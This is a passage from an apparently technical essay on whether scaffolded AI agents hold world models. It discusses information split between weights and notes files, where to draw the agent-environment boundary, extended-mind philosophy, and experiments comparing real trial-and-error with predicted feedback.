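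Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent may need to remember only that it should turn left, which is far less than a full transition function. Its memory also need not distinguish two mazes if the same actions are good in both. To prove that the memory approximately determines the local transition probabilities, they further assume that it is sufficient to predict the values of a rich set of goals that test what happens one step ahead.

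The theorem supports the distinction between what is common to the class and what is particular to one environment. It doesn't show where a scaffolded agent keeps the particulars, because "memory" in the proof means anything computed from the agent's history. That could be a line in a notes file or an activation that lasts only until the end of the session.

The assumption about timing often fails in practice. A coding agent may work on a popular open-source project that appeared in its training data, in which case I(E; W) could be large. I(E; W) could also be large for a puzzle that closely resembles older ones, as Gemini 3 Deep Think's use of an unstated colour code suggests. If developers keep updating the weights while the agent works, the weights can also come to encode details of the environment directly.

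### When a part has no share of its own

The terms of the chain rule depend on the order in which we list the parts, so we can't read them as shares and say, for instance, that 80% of the model is in the memory.

Suppose the weights and a file both record which of the two doors the agent faces. If we count the weights first, we attribute the whole bit to them and none to the file, because the file adds no information once the weights are known. If we count the file first, we attribute the whole bit to the file, and this calculation is equally correct.

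A cipher produces the opposite problem. Suppose training sets one number in the weights, the key, to 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the environment. During play, the agent works out which door it faces and writes one digit in its file. If the key is 0, it writes 1 for a door that opens 70% of the time and 0 for a door that opens 20% of the time. If the key is 1, it reverses the digits. Someone who reads only the file learns nothing about which door it is, because both digits are equally likely for either door. Someone who reads only the weights also learns nothing about it, because they find only the key. Someone who reads both can tell which door it is.

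In this case, neither the weights nor the file alone contains any information about the environment, but together they contain all of it. When we apply the chain rule, we assign the bit to whichever part we count second.

| Where the information is | Credit if weights come first | Credit if file comes first | After deleting the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the file | weights 0, file 1 | file 1, weights 0 | the agent loses the bit |
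| Copied in both | weights 1, file 0 | file 1, weights 0 | the agent keeps the bit |
| Cipher in the file, key in the weights | weights 0, file 1 | file 0, weights 1 | the agent loses the bit |

Only the first arrangement gives each part a share that doesn't depend on the order. In the other cases, averaging over the two orders would give a definite but not very helpful answer. It would assign half a bit to the weights and half a bit to the file for both the copies and the cipher, although deleting the file does no harm with the copies and destroys the information with the cipher.

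The cipher also limits what we can infer from frozen weights, because an agent can depend on its particular weights even when they contain no information about the environment. The key is independent of the environment, so I(E; W) is zero, but an agent whose weights held a different key would misread the file and fail.

Real agents don't usually encrypt their notes, and notes in plain English are much closer to the first row of the table. But notes often contain private shorthand whose meaning depends on conventions recorded elsewhere. Nayebi's strongest result about the structure inside agents is also compatible with encrypted notes and private shorthand. He proves that, under certain assumptions that rule out unnecessary distinctions, any two agents whose regret approaches zero must distinguish the same decision-relevant situations. Their internal states have to match only up to an invertible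 recoding, and a cipher is an invertible recoding for anyone who has the key.

Mutual information also doesn't measure the computation needed to use information. Suppose a file contains the complete source code of a deterministic game. The file determines every transition, so a planner that works out a winning route adds zero bits about the environment. But without a planner in its weights or in a tool, the agent could have all the rules and still lose.

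## What counts as part of the agent?

The calculations so far have treated the weights, memory and tools as parts of one agent. It would be just as natural to call the network the agent and count its memory and tools as part of its environment. The theorem takes an agent and an environment as given, so whoever applies it has to choose the boundary between them. That choice affects what the theorem proves and sometimes whether it applies.

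### A wide boundary and a narrow one

Suppose an agent in the maze game opens its notes, runs patrol_solver.py and then presses a key. Under a wide boundary, the agent is the whole scaffolded system, and it has taken one action, the key press. Opening the notes and running the program were part of working out which key to press. ARC Prize counts actions this way. Under a narrow boundary, the agent is the network alone, and it has taken three actions. The notes and the program's output are observations, just as the grid is.

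Let x be the state of the game, m the contents of the files and t the state of the tools. The two boundaries then give the following agents and environments.

| | Wide boundary | Narrow boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | network, memory, tools and control loop | network |
| State of the environment | x | (x, m, t) |
| Actions | key presses | key presses and tool calls |
| Observations | grids | grids, file contents and tool outputs |

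Researchers disagree about where the agent ends and its environment begins. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, identifies the agent's policy with the network's weights and calls memory an "externalized repository". *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) gives the agent a memory and a rule for updating it, but puts the tools behind an external interface. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* ties memory closely to the agent's decisions, yet it lists changing a shared memory buffer among the actions that alter the environment, along with editing a software repository. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) draws the narrowest boundary of the four. It treats a calculator as an external environment and even the text a model writes as actions in a "language environment".

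The theorem applies to the wide boundary with little adjustment, but any model it guarantees then belongs to the whole system, so the result can be uninformative. A scaffold that included an exact copy of the game's program could give the system a perfect world model even if the network knew nothing about the game. The narrow boundary looks more useful for finding out what the network has learned, because any guaranteed model would have to be in the network. But it causes several problems for the proof.

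### An agent that checks its notes first

In the extraction procedure, the agent bets on how often a door will open and chooses its side by starting with either action a or action b. In the proof by Richens and colleagues, any other first action gives no chance of success. Reading a file is an action under the narrow boundary, so a careful network that always reads its notes first fails every one of these goals, whatever the notes contain. Its failure rate is 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

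To meet the regret bound, the network has to choose between a and b using only its weights and whatever is already in its context when the question arrives. Randomly starting with a lookup some of the time doesn't help much. If the network does this a fraction q of the time, its chance of success is at most (1 − q) times the best chance, so the version of the bound that Cifuentes uses for random agents requires q to be no greater than δ. With δ = 0.1, the network can start with a lookup at most a tenth of the time.

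Reasoning may count as an action too. If every token is an action in a language environment, a network that writes a sentence of reasoning before its opening move has already failed. Few people would accept a definition of competence that rules out thinking, so anyone who uses the narrow boundary needs a rule for which outputs are actions. It isn't obvious why that rule should let a network work something out on a scratchpad but not read what it wrote there yesterday.

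A researcher could reword the goals to permit lookups, but the simplest rewording, which requires only that the agent take the opening action at some point, doesn't work. The agent could take both a and b before the first trial, run the trials, and be certain to win, because the number of successes is always either at most r or more than r. The researcher would then learn nothing about the door from its choices.

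A better rule is that the agent's bet depends on which of a and b it takes first, even if it takes other actions before that. The agent could then read its files before choosing, and the best chances would be the same as in the original proof. But a network with no information about the door could now copy the answer from a file. Its success would show that the network and the file together determine a model, as the wide boundary already implied.

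Some scaffolds avoid the problem by loading the notes before the network's first call. The formula in *From Storage to Experience* does this by including the retrieved memory among the inputs to the network's choice. A network that receives the number 0.7 in its input can make the right bet from the start, but the number is then part of the enlarged environment's starting state, and the network has only read it. Cifuentes requires agents to meet the regret bound from every starting state. If some possible starting states have empty or mistaken notes, the network has to supply the door's probability itself.

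### Memory that only grows

The theorem also assumes that the environment is communicating, so that the agent can get back to any state. Under the narrow boundary, the files are part of the state. If the scaffold adds a line to a log after every move and never removes any, the environment never returns to an earlier state, even if the player walks back to the same square. A conversation transcript has the same effect until the scaffold trims it. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests treating a partially observed environment as a process whose state is the full history of actions and observations, which also only grows.

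The extraction goals then become useless. They require the agent to return to state s for each trial, but no policy can return even once when the log keeps growing. The best achievable chance of meeting any goal with two or more trials is therefore zero. The regret bound requires only 1 − δ times that chance, which is also zero, so every agent meets the bound on these goals, including one that always presses the same key.

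An agent that can edit its files could restore the earlier text before each trial. But it could not unsend an email or turn back a clock, and any tool with a lasting effect raises the same problem. A more promising fix is to replace s with the set of all states in which the game is in a certain position, whatever the log contains. The theorem's goals may already refer to sets of states. The proof would probably still hold as long as the log doesn't affect the game, and the recovered model would describe only the game. The network would still have to make its first move without a lookup.

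### A model of the tools as well

Without that repair, any model extracted under the narrow boundary describes the tools as well as the game. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. Adding a file that stores one bit, with one action to set the bit and another to clear it, gives 40 states, 7 actions and 11,200 probabilities. A ten-bit file with a pair of actions for each bit gives more than 10 billion.

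Most of these entries are trivial, because writing to a file almost always has the expected effect. But to model an environment that contains a search engine, a network would have to predict which results each query returns. The theorem's premise would also have to hold for goals about search results, such as getting a certain page more than seven times in ten tries. An agent can excel at the maze game without being competent at such goals.

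### Competence decides which boundary contains a model

The narrow boundary can still be correct, since a network may well be able to place the right bets without opening a file. The theorem then implies that the network determines a model of the game by itself. If it places the right bets only when its notes are available, the model lies within a boundary around the network and the notes. If it also needs a planning program, the boundary has to include that program. The model lies within whichever boundary meets the competence condition, and testing is needed to show that a boundary meets it.

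An agent can pass the test for containing a world model under more than one definition of its boundary. A network that passes alone will usually still pass with its scaffold attached, in which case both the network and the larger system contain a world model. But a scaffolded agent's success doesn't show that its network would pass alone.

Where we draw the boundary also changes how we describe the edited file from the previous section. Under the wide boundary, changing 0.7 to 0.2 creates a different agent, whereas under the narrow boundary it leaves the agent the same and puts misleading information in its environment.

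### Does an agent have an edge of its own?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that no fact about the system settles where the agent ends independently of what anyone wants to prove. Richens and Abel worked on both this paper and the theorem. The paper starts from four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. It argues that an observer has to make a choice before judging any of the four, and calls the whole set of choices a reference frame.

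The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example of how the boundary can shift. When a person uses a stick, we may count the stick as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. Whether something is adaptive also depends on what we count as adapting. A fixed rule that gives one output for each input is adaptive if any change in the output counts, but not if only a change in the rule itself counts. The same is true of a network with frozen weights, because different notes lead it to different moves but the rule that connects them never changes.

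Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and offer no formal proof. They also accept that the boundary may differ from the other three conditions, since choosing a boundary may amount to choosing which system to talk about. That seems the right way to understand scaffolded agents. If one researcher asks whether the network meets the regret bound and another asks whether the network with its files does, they are asking about different systems, and each question has a definite answer.

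Jiang shows how much an analysis can depend on where the agent's boundary is drawn, even when the system's behaviour stays the same. In his example, a learner predicts the reward in two equally likely situations, A and B. The only available action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, but the learner cannot tell them apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If the step that merges A and B is part of the agent, the true rewards are 1 and 0, and the prediction is wrong every time. If that step is part of the environment, there is only one situation, with an average reward of 0.5, and the prediction is exactly right. A standard performance guarantee then gives a lower bound on average reward of −0.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, although the learner's actual average is 0.5 in both.

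Even the transition function depends on the boundary. Jiang notes that we can rewrite any random environment as a deterministic one by including its random-number generator in the state. A door that opens 70% of the time then always opens in some states and never opens in others. A world model that gives the door a 0.7 chance of opening is exact if the state leaves out the generator. If the state includes it, the model is off by 0.3 in states where the door opens and by 0.7 in states where it doesn't.

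A fixed policy's average reward doesn't depend on where we draw the boundary, because we can measure it by running the policy. But the best achievable reward does, and the theorem defines regret relative to the best policy. Richens and colleagues prove that adding an action to an environment may raise the best achievable chance of reaching a goal but never lowers it. Suppose a sensor shows which way the patrols are facing, and the best policy wins 90% of games with the sensor and 50% without it. An agent that never uses the sensor and wins half its games has a failure rate of 0 if the sensor isn't among the available actions and about 0.44 (1 − 0.5/0.9) if it is.

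Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, look for agents by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse can step left or right on an icy floor, and it slips the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so stepping right finds it 70% of the time and stepping left finds it 30% of the time. If the experimenters reduce the chance of cheese on the right to 10% and the mouse learns of the change, it switches to stepping left, which is now the better choice. A rock blocking a pipe would not move if someone widened the pipe, so it isn't an agent.

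The definition often excludes the object people have in mind and includes the process that made it. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rebuilt the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that a policy learned in training and then frozen is generally not an agent, although the training process is.

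Language models complicate this verdict because they can respond to new information while their weights stay fixed. Suppose the designers of the maze game swap the effects of the left and right keys. A network that begins each session with an empty context may discover the swap and adjust, but it will have to rediscover the swap every session unless it can record it in a notes file. By this test, the network alone may qualify as an agent within a session, but the case for counting the notes as part of the agent is much stronger over many sessions.

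The test still depends on the observer's choices. It distinguishes ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from mechanism variables, such as the chance of slipping, which control how the ordinary ones depend on each other. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that a researcher can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and that the algorithm finds an agent only when they are present. Kenton and colleagues also say that their results depend on the choice of variables.

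### Otto's notebook

Philosophers debated what counts as part of a human mind well before language models could store notes. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it.

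"The Extended Mind" relies on what philosophers now call the parity principle. If part of the world works in a way that we would readily call thinking had it happened in a person's head, then it is part of that person's thinking. Otto's notebook explains his trip in the same way that Inga's memory explains hers.

Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto had a belief about the museum's address before he read his notebook. The alternative is that he believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the museum when he read it. They say this adds a pointless step, since nobody would explain Inga's trip by saying that she believed the address was in her memory. They also imagine a twin of Otto who has written 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. The twin goes to 51st Street, and on their view he had a false belief all along. The agent with the edited file is in much the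 same position.

Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person can look up as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it and rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get at what is in it, and trusts what he finds without further thought. They tentatively add the condition that he consciously accepted the information at some point in the past.

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, turn the conditions about constant and easy access into a time limit for language agents. They measured about 100 microseconds for a lookup in a memory store running inside the agent's process, and about 110 milliseconds for a round trip to a cloud database. If each reasoning step takes a second and memory may use a tenth of the total time, a fast store with a small local model to encode the queries allows about 950 lookups per step. A cloud store that also encodes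 its queries over the network allows about one every three steps. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that the fast store can become part of the agent's working memory, while the slow one is a tool that the agent consults.

In one experiment, the scaffold checked each proposed action against a record of earlier ones, within a fixed time budget. Adding a 110-millisecond delay to lookups raised the number of redundant actions from 0 out of 12 to 7.2 out of 12. With that delay, the budget was too short for even one lookup, so the result shows little more than that an agent can't benefit from a memory it has no time to read.

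Their finding from a separate task seems more informative. Agents saved as many as 17 items to the fast store but read from it only once per run, through a window that showed at most eight. The agents could easily access the store but lacked Otto's habit of consulting his notebook. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that the control loop has to supply that habit.

Speed makes no difference to the theorem, because its goals have no time limit. A file that takes an hour to open is as much a part of the system as one that opens instantly, provided the boundary includes both. Zhou and colleagues set aside Clark and Chalmers's stronger claims about minds and take from them the practical lesson that where to draw the line between agent and environment is a design choice that affects performance.

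### Being connected to a mind and being part of one

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue against Clark and Chalmers in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001). In later work, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark and Chalmers of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that something is part of a thinking process because it is connected to one. One of their examples is an air conditioner, where refrigerant evaporates in a coil. The evaporation depends on a compressor, a valve and ducts, but it doesn't spread to the ducts. Otto's thinking might similarly depend on his notebook without taking place in it.

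Adams and Aizawa also propose a test for what counts as part of a mind. They argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas marks on paper mean something only because people have agreed on what they mean. On this test, the notebook can't be part of Otto's mind, however often he consults it.

Clark replied that the question is whether the notebook belongs to a system that thinks, not whether the notebook itself thinks. A single neuron in the visual cortex doesn't see anything, but it is part of a system that does. Khan and Lipizzi concede more to the objection. They accept that measuring a store's speed cannot show that it is part of a cognitive process, and claim only that a fast store does the same job as the agent's working memory.

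Adams and Aizawa's warning applies to language agents in one respect, since a network doesn't contain a model of the patrols merely because it can open a file that describes them. But the theorem doesn't need coupling to show that the larger system contains a model. The file is inside the system because the researcher drew the boundary around it, and the theorem doesn't imply that the file thinks. The test about meaning may not separate the file from the network either, because a network learns to use English words from text that people wrote. Someone who says that a notes file borrows its meaning from human convention may have to say the same about the weights.

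### The person in the room

A similar dispute about understanding is central to John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to assemble strings of symbols that are good answers, without understanding any of them. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. According to the "systems reply", the person is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including the rule book and the scraps of paper, understands Chinese.

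Searle answers by imagining that the person memorises the rule book, does all the work mentally and leaves the room. The whole system is then inside the person, who still doesn't understand Chinese. Some defenders of the systems reply, such as the philosopher David Cole, respond that the person's brain may then support a second mind that understands Chinese although the person doesn't.

Moving information from an agent's notes file into its network changes where the predictive model is. Suppose developers train the network until its weights encode the file's contents, then delete the file. If the agent's choices stay the same, the same model can be extracted from them, but the network now determines that model on its own. Similarly, if the person in Searle's Chinese room memorises the rule book, they then hold all the information needed to answer in Chinese, whether or not they understand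 any Chinese. So Searle's argument doesn't count against the theorem, but it does count against treating a recovered model as proof that the agent understands its environment.

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini apply the idea of a whole system to language agents. They discuss agents that record their observations and plans as English sentences, such as the characters in a simulated town. They compare the language model to a cerebral cortex because it does most of the processing, while the agent's beliefs, desires and plans are written in files. On this view, a sentence is a belief because the agent retrieves it, reasons from it and acts on it.

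This argument holds only to the extent that the written sentences guide the agent's behaviour. A network also relies on assumptions in its weights that no file records, and it can ignore a sentence it has read. If the notes state that patrols move two cells but the agent keeps planning for one, it is hard to argue that the agent believes the note. Editing the note and checking whether the agent's moves change would show whether the agent relies on it.

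### A notes file, a shared database and a web search

These arguments lead to different conclusions about whether three stores that language agents commonly use are part of the agent. The table applies each argument to cases it mostly wasn't written to address.

| | Private notes file | Shared database | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Chalmers | Part of the agent, if the agent always has it, routinely reads it and trusts it | Doubtful, because other people can change the entries and the agent has reason to check them | A tool, because results vary and don't deserve automatic trust |
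| Adams and Aizawa | A tool, however much the agent depends on it | A tool | A tool |
| Systems reply | Part of the system, like the paper in the room | Part of a larger system that includes the other users | Outside help, as if the room had a telephone |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Contains the agent's beliefs, if it acts on them | Contains its beliefs only where it relies on the entries as its own | Supplies observations, which may become beliefs once the agent saves them |

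Most of these distinctions don't affect the theorem, but the shared database is a problem wherever we draw the boundary. Suppose several agents and a few people edit a table of door probabilities. If the table is inside the agent, the agent's policy changes whenever someone else makes an edit, even partway through extraction. If the table is outside, the environment changes without the agent acting. The theorem allows this only if the changes follow fixed probabilities, which human edits rarely do.

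Web search has the same problem on a larger scale, since millions of people edit the pages and the search company changes how it ranks them. A researcher could avoid the problem by giving the agent a frozen copy of the table or search results, which would then work like a private notes file.

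## Can looking things up or trying them out replace a model?

An agent that can search the web can look up a fact instead of storing it, and an agent that can act freely can press a button to find out what it does. Either ability might seem to make a stored model of the environment unnecessary. The best-known statement of the case for trying things out comes from *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991): "The world is its own best model."

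### Robots that kept looking

Brooks was reacting against earlier mobile robots such as Shakey, which sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned a route through it and only then moved. These robots were very slow and worked in places that hardly changed. In some experiments, someone secretly moved one of Shakey's blocks, and the robot could notice only later, if the block mattered to its current task. Brooks's robot Allen kept no such model and checked its sensors continually. He reports that Allen did better than one of the earlier robots at comparable tasks, with much less computation.

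In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh accepts that a great deal of behaviour works this way. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, a player who can't tell which of five pieces fits a gap can try one, and if it doesn't fit, the mismatch shows what to look for. The player doesn't need to plan, because a correct piece never spoils a later move. Kirsh concludes that agents can rely on what they perceive only if it is enough to pick out actions with "no irreversibly bad downstream effects". He lists activities that don't meet this condition, including dealing with other agents, guarding against dangers still out of sight, and working out how many sheets of paper a parcel needs.

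### Eight buttons and one door

Suppose one of eight buttons opens a door, and the agent's weights contain no information about which one. If a light marks the working button, the agent can do as Brooks recommends and press whichever button is lit. It needs a rule about lights but no record of where the button is.

Without the light, an agent that can retry freely presses the buttons from left to right and always succeeds. The working button is equally likely to be in any position, so this takes (1 + 2 + … + 8)/8 = 4.5 presses on average. If a wrong press locks the door for good, the agent succeeds one time in eight. If the number of retries is limited, the results, averaged over the eight possible doors, fall between these extremes.

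| Presses allowed | Agent with no information | Agent that knows the button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

Trial and error depends on memory too. An agent that presses buttons at random and remembers nothing will repeat failed presses and take 8 presses on average. An agent that keeps a record never repeats a failed press, and if the first seven buttons fail, it can predict that the eighth will work.

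Once the door opens, the agent's history contains a line such as "button 5 opened the door". Identifying one button among eight takes three bits of information, which were not in the weights at the start but are now in the history. The agent therefore did without this piece of a model only until it acquired it by trying the buttons.

### Why the theorem covers one case and not the other

The regret bound compares an agent, from its first action, with the best policy for the door it faces. If the goal is to open the door eventually, the best policy always succeeds, and so does an agent with no information that presses every button in turn. Its failure rate is 0 because the theorem doesn't penalise slowness. If the goal is to open the door with the first press, the best policy still always succeeds, but an agent that starts with the wrong button fails.

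The goals in the extraction procedure resemble the second case, because the agent has to commit before it sees any results. Suppose an agent has no information about which of eight buttons opens the door. A researcher offers it a separate bet on each button, and each time it bets that the button won't open the door. It wins seven bets and is certain to lose the one on the button that does. Its average failure rate is one in eight, but its worst failure rate on a single bet is 1, so Theorem 1 guarantees nothing about it.

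The argument depends on the commitment in the bet. A lock would not be a good substitute for that commitment, because the theorem excludes environments with irreversible changes. Richens and colleagues still connect the theorem to irreversible mistakes. They suggest that an agent that had to solve such goals without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure could kill it, would have to meet the regret bound and so would need a model.

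An agent that learns by trying can still pass the test later. Let π be its policy at the start, and let r be the record of its first session. If the scaffold loads that record at the start of the next session, the agent's policy is

π_r(h, g) = π(r followed by h, g)

The two policies use the same weights, but π loses one of the eight bets and π_r can win them all. The theorem then applies to π_r, and the model it guarantees is in the network and the record together. If someone deletes the record, the agent needs 4.5 presses again. If the working button changes every session, the record is useless, and the agent keeps only the general method of trying each button once.

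Richens and colleagues accept that agents will need some learning of this kind wherever nobody can work out the environment's dynamics in advance. They add that the speed of interaction limits this learning. For example, an agent that has to press buttons to learn what they do can learn only as fast as it can press them.

### What a web search supplies

A search engine can let the agent learn from button presses that someone else made. If a web page names the working button, the agent can open the door on its first attempt. Reading the page can't lock the door, so search can help where trial and error can't. But if such pages are right 80% of the time and the agent has no other evidence, it succeeds 80% of the time and discovers a mistake only after the irreversible press. Search also can't find the answer for a new game that nobody has written about.

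The network also has to apply what it finds. If the page says that the working button is third from the left, but its writer entered the room from the opposite side, the agent should press the sixth. Kirsh makes a similar point about advice, which people often phrase from a viewpoint other than the listener's, so the listener has to translate it before acting on it. Search can replace a stored fact more easily than it can replace this sort of reasoning.

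*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict what will happen on a computer, including whether they can identify the next state of the screen and recognise when a task has passed a milestone. The models could not reliably simulate long procedures, because they invent details, rely on outdated training data, and build each prediction on the last. If a model were right about 95% of single steps, for example, it would get a 20-step sequence entirely right only about 36% of the time. Mei and colleagues therefore retrieve tutorials and give them to the model while it simulates. The tutorials improve the model's predictions but don't replace them.

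It also matters who chooses the text in the prompt. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic environment may be too large to fit in a prompt. If a scaffold assembles the context by fixed rules, it can leave out details that the outcome depends on and include a lot of irrelevant material.

An agent can search well without being able to predict the results, so skill with a search tool is poor evidence that the network holds the facts. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes factual knowledge of the world as the main ability needed to predict search results, and a network that could predict them accurately would have little reason to search.

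### When real trials are too costly

A model that predicts the right button saves an average of 3.5 presses. That matters little when a press takes a second, but it saves a week when each press is a two-day training run. A model is also more useful when the number of actions is limited, as in games that score players by how few moves they make.

*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) argues that the time and expense of acting are now the main obstacle to better agents in fields such as robotics, machine-learning engineering and laboratory science, where checking a single result can take days or months. Even quick, inexpensive actions can be unsuitable for practice, since an agent learning to use a computer on a live account could move someone's money or do other lasting damage. Yang proposes that agents should practise mostly inside a learned model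 and act in the real world sparingly, using each real result to improve both the agent and the model. The model should also predict the time and expense of actions, so that an agent can try quick ones before committing hours to a slow one.

Yang offers an argument, not an experiment, and it is mostly about how to train agents. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) makes a similar proposal for agents at work, in which the agent consults a less resource-intensive substitute for the environment before making any move that would take many resources or can't be undone. The paper counts remembering similar situations and checking plans as world modelling, along with predicting the next state. This definition is much broader than the one Richens and colleagues use, and it makes looking something up part of having a world model.

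### Comparing real feedback with predicted outcomes

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of trying actions out and predicting their effects. It tested three agents on 233 tasks across three sandboxed websites. The first agent reacted only to the current page. The second explored several branches by clicking through them, and backed out of a bad branch by resetting the site and repeating its earlier clicks. The third, WebDreamer, asked a language model to describe what each candidate action would change, scored the descriptions for progress towards the goal, and carried out the best action.

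| | Reacting | Exploring by real clicks | Predicting with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, of 233 | 41 | 61 | 55 |
| Steps per shopping task | 4.5 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| Seconds per shopping task | 88 | 786 | 179 |

Real feedback did best, as expected when the agent can retry without penalty. But it completed only six more tasks than prediction, which could easily be chance, and it took more than four times as long. Outside the sandbox, real exploration wasn't possible, because nobody can reset a live shop after placing an order. There, prediction raised the number of completed tasks from 26 to 37 out of 100 on one benchmark and from 21 to 26 out of 104 on another. These gains are also small enough to leave some doubt, and the experiments used GPT-4o, which is much weaker than current models.

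WebDreamer completed more tasks when its predictions were better. With the small model Qwen2-VL-7B supplying them, it completed 40 of the 233 tasks, no better than reacting. After Gu and colleagues trained that model on 3.1 million examples of how web pages change, the number rose to 51. They also found predicting one step ahead worked best, so WebDreamer looked at the real page after every action, and in that respect it still followed Brooks.

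Qwen-AgentWorld argues that an agent that can predict feedback before acting should in principle do at least as well as one that can't, since it could ignore the predictions. In practice, an agent may trust bad predictions. On the second live benchmark, WebDreamer with a larger untrained simulator completed 19 tasks, two fewer than the agent that acted without predicting.

Prediction is also starting to replace expensive experiments. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to propose changes to how other language models are built. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good outcomes, would have required about 25,600 proposals. Testing them all with real training runs, at 45 GPU-hours each, would have cost over $16 million. Instead, a second language model predicted how much each proposal would help, using a list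 of real experimental results in its context.

Lin and colleagues then tested the trained network with real training runs on tasks it had not seen. On models that write text one token at a time, its proposals reduced the error measure by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte. The much larger commercial model GPT-6-sol achieved 6.5, and 6.2 when it had 300 real results in its context. Fine-tuning the same small network on the successful proposals among those 300 made its proposals increase the error by an average of 23.0. Lin and colleagues compared a lot of predicted feedback with a little real feedback, so these results don't show that predicted feedback is better. They did not test the version with a lot of real feedback, which would have cost $16 million. Their network's proposals were also riskier than those of GPT-6-sol with the 300 results, with about 39% doing harm compared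 with 30%.

The predictions stayed useful only because Lin and colleagues periodically ran some of the highest-rated proposals for real and added the results to the predictor's context. Without these updates, the predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than random guessing would, because training had pushed the network towards proposals that the predictor overrated. Picking the top-rated proposals can lead to large overestimates even when the predictor is unbiased. If 100 proposals are all equally worthless and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the top-rated proposal will look about 2.5 points better than it is. The predictor's weights stayed frozen throughout, so it learned from the new experiments only through its context.

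*MLE-World* (2026) presents a coding agent that can either predict a program's output or run the program to check. A language model makes the prediction from the code, the data, the available libraries and the time allowed, and the agent uses it to choose and debug programs. A separate gate controls when the agent runs a program.

Kirsh put other agents first on his list of things that acting without a model can't handle, but they are also particularly hard to predict. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested this with Diplomacy, a board game in which players submit their orders at the same time. An agent made plans inside a language model that simulated the game, and the researchers replayed its orders in the real game engine. When the simulator wasn't given the other players' orders, plans did better in the simulation than in the real game. Using the simulator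 to choose between moves helped mainly when it was given everyone else's orders, which a real player never has.

An agent also has to judge when a prediction is worth making. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) let agents choose at every step between carrying out an action and simulating it without changing the real environment, and found that they failed to use the simulations for foresight. Even an accurate simulator doesn't help an agent that doesn't call it or that ignores its predictions.

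## What happens when an agent writes its world model down?

An agent can write its own simulator during a task and keep it in external memory. In *MEMENTO 3*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this while the network's weights stay frozen. Their agent, Memento 3, plays the ARC-AGI-3 games. It records what happens, writes rules that would explain the record, turns the rules into a program and plans its moves by running that program.

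The network is Claude Opus 5, set to extra-high reasoning effort. Zhao and colleagues adapted the scaffold from baseline1, which Rodionov (2026) presented in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*. Rodionov supplied a scripted controller, fixed interfaces for the program, software that checks the program against past observations, and software that carries out plans. He included no knowledge of particular games, so the network has to work out each game's rules.

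### A record, a rulebook and a program

Zhao and colleagues write what the agent has stored after t actions as

Z_t = (H_t, ψ_t, θ_t)

H, the interaction record, lists every action taken and every grid observed. ψ is the rulebook, a text file in which the network describes the objects, the effects of each action and the condition for completing a level. The network can leave a question open in the rulebook if it has no answer yet. θ is a Python program that implements the rulebook by predicting the whole next grid and whether the level is complete. Because the weights are frozen, the agent can keep what it learns about a game only in Z.

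In one of the paper's examples, the rulebook has a rule that a badge flips into its mirror image. The agent acts, and the scaffold adds the action and the new grid to the record. The badge has turned clockwise instead, which contradicts the program's prediction. The network can keep both files, rewrite the rule, or repair the program if the rule was right but the code implemented it badly. Here the rule was wrong, so the network replaces it with a rotation rule and writes new code to match.

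The revised files must pass two checks before the agent can plan with them. First, software replays every recorded action through the program and compares the predicted grids with the real ones. All 4,096 cells must match in every frame, so a change that fixes the latest wrong prediction fails if it breaks the prediction of an earlier frame. Second, the network reads both files and judges whether the code does what the rulebook states, but no separate software verifies this judgement.

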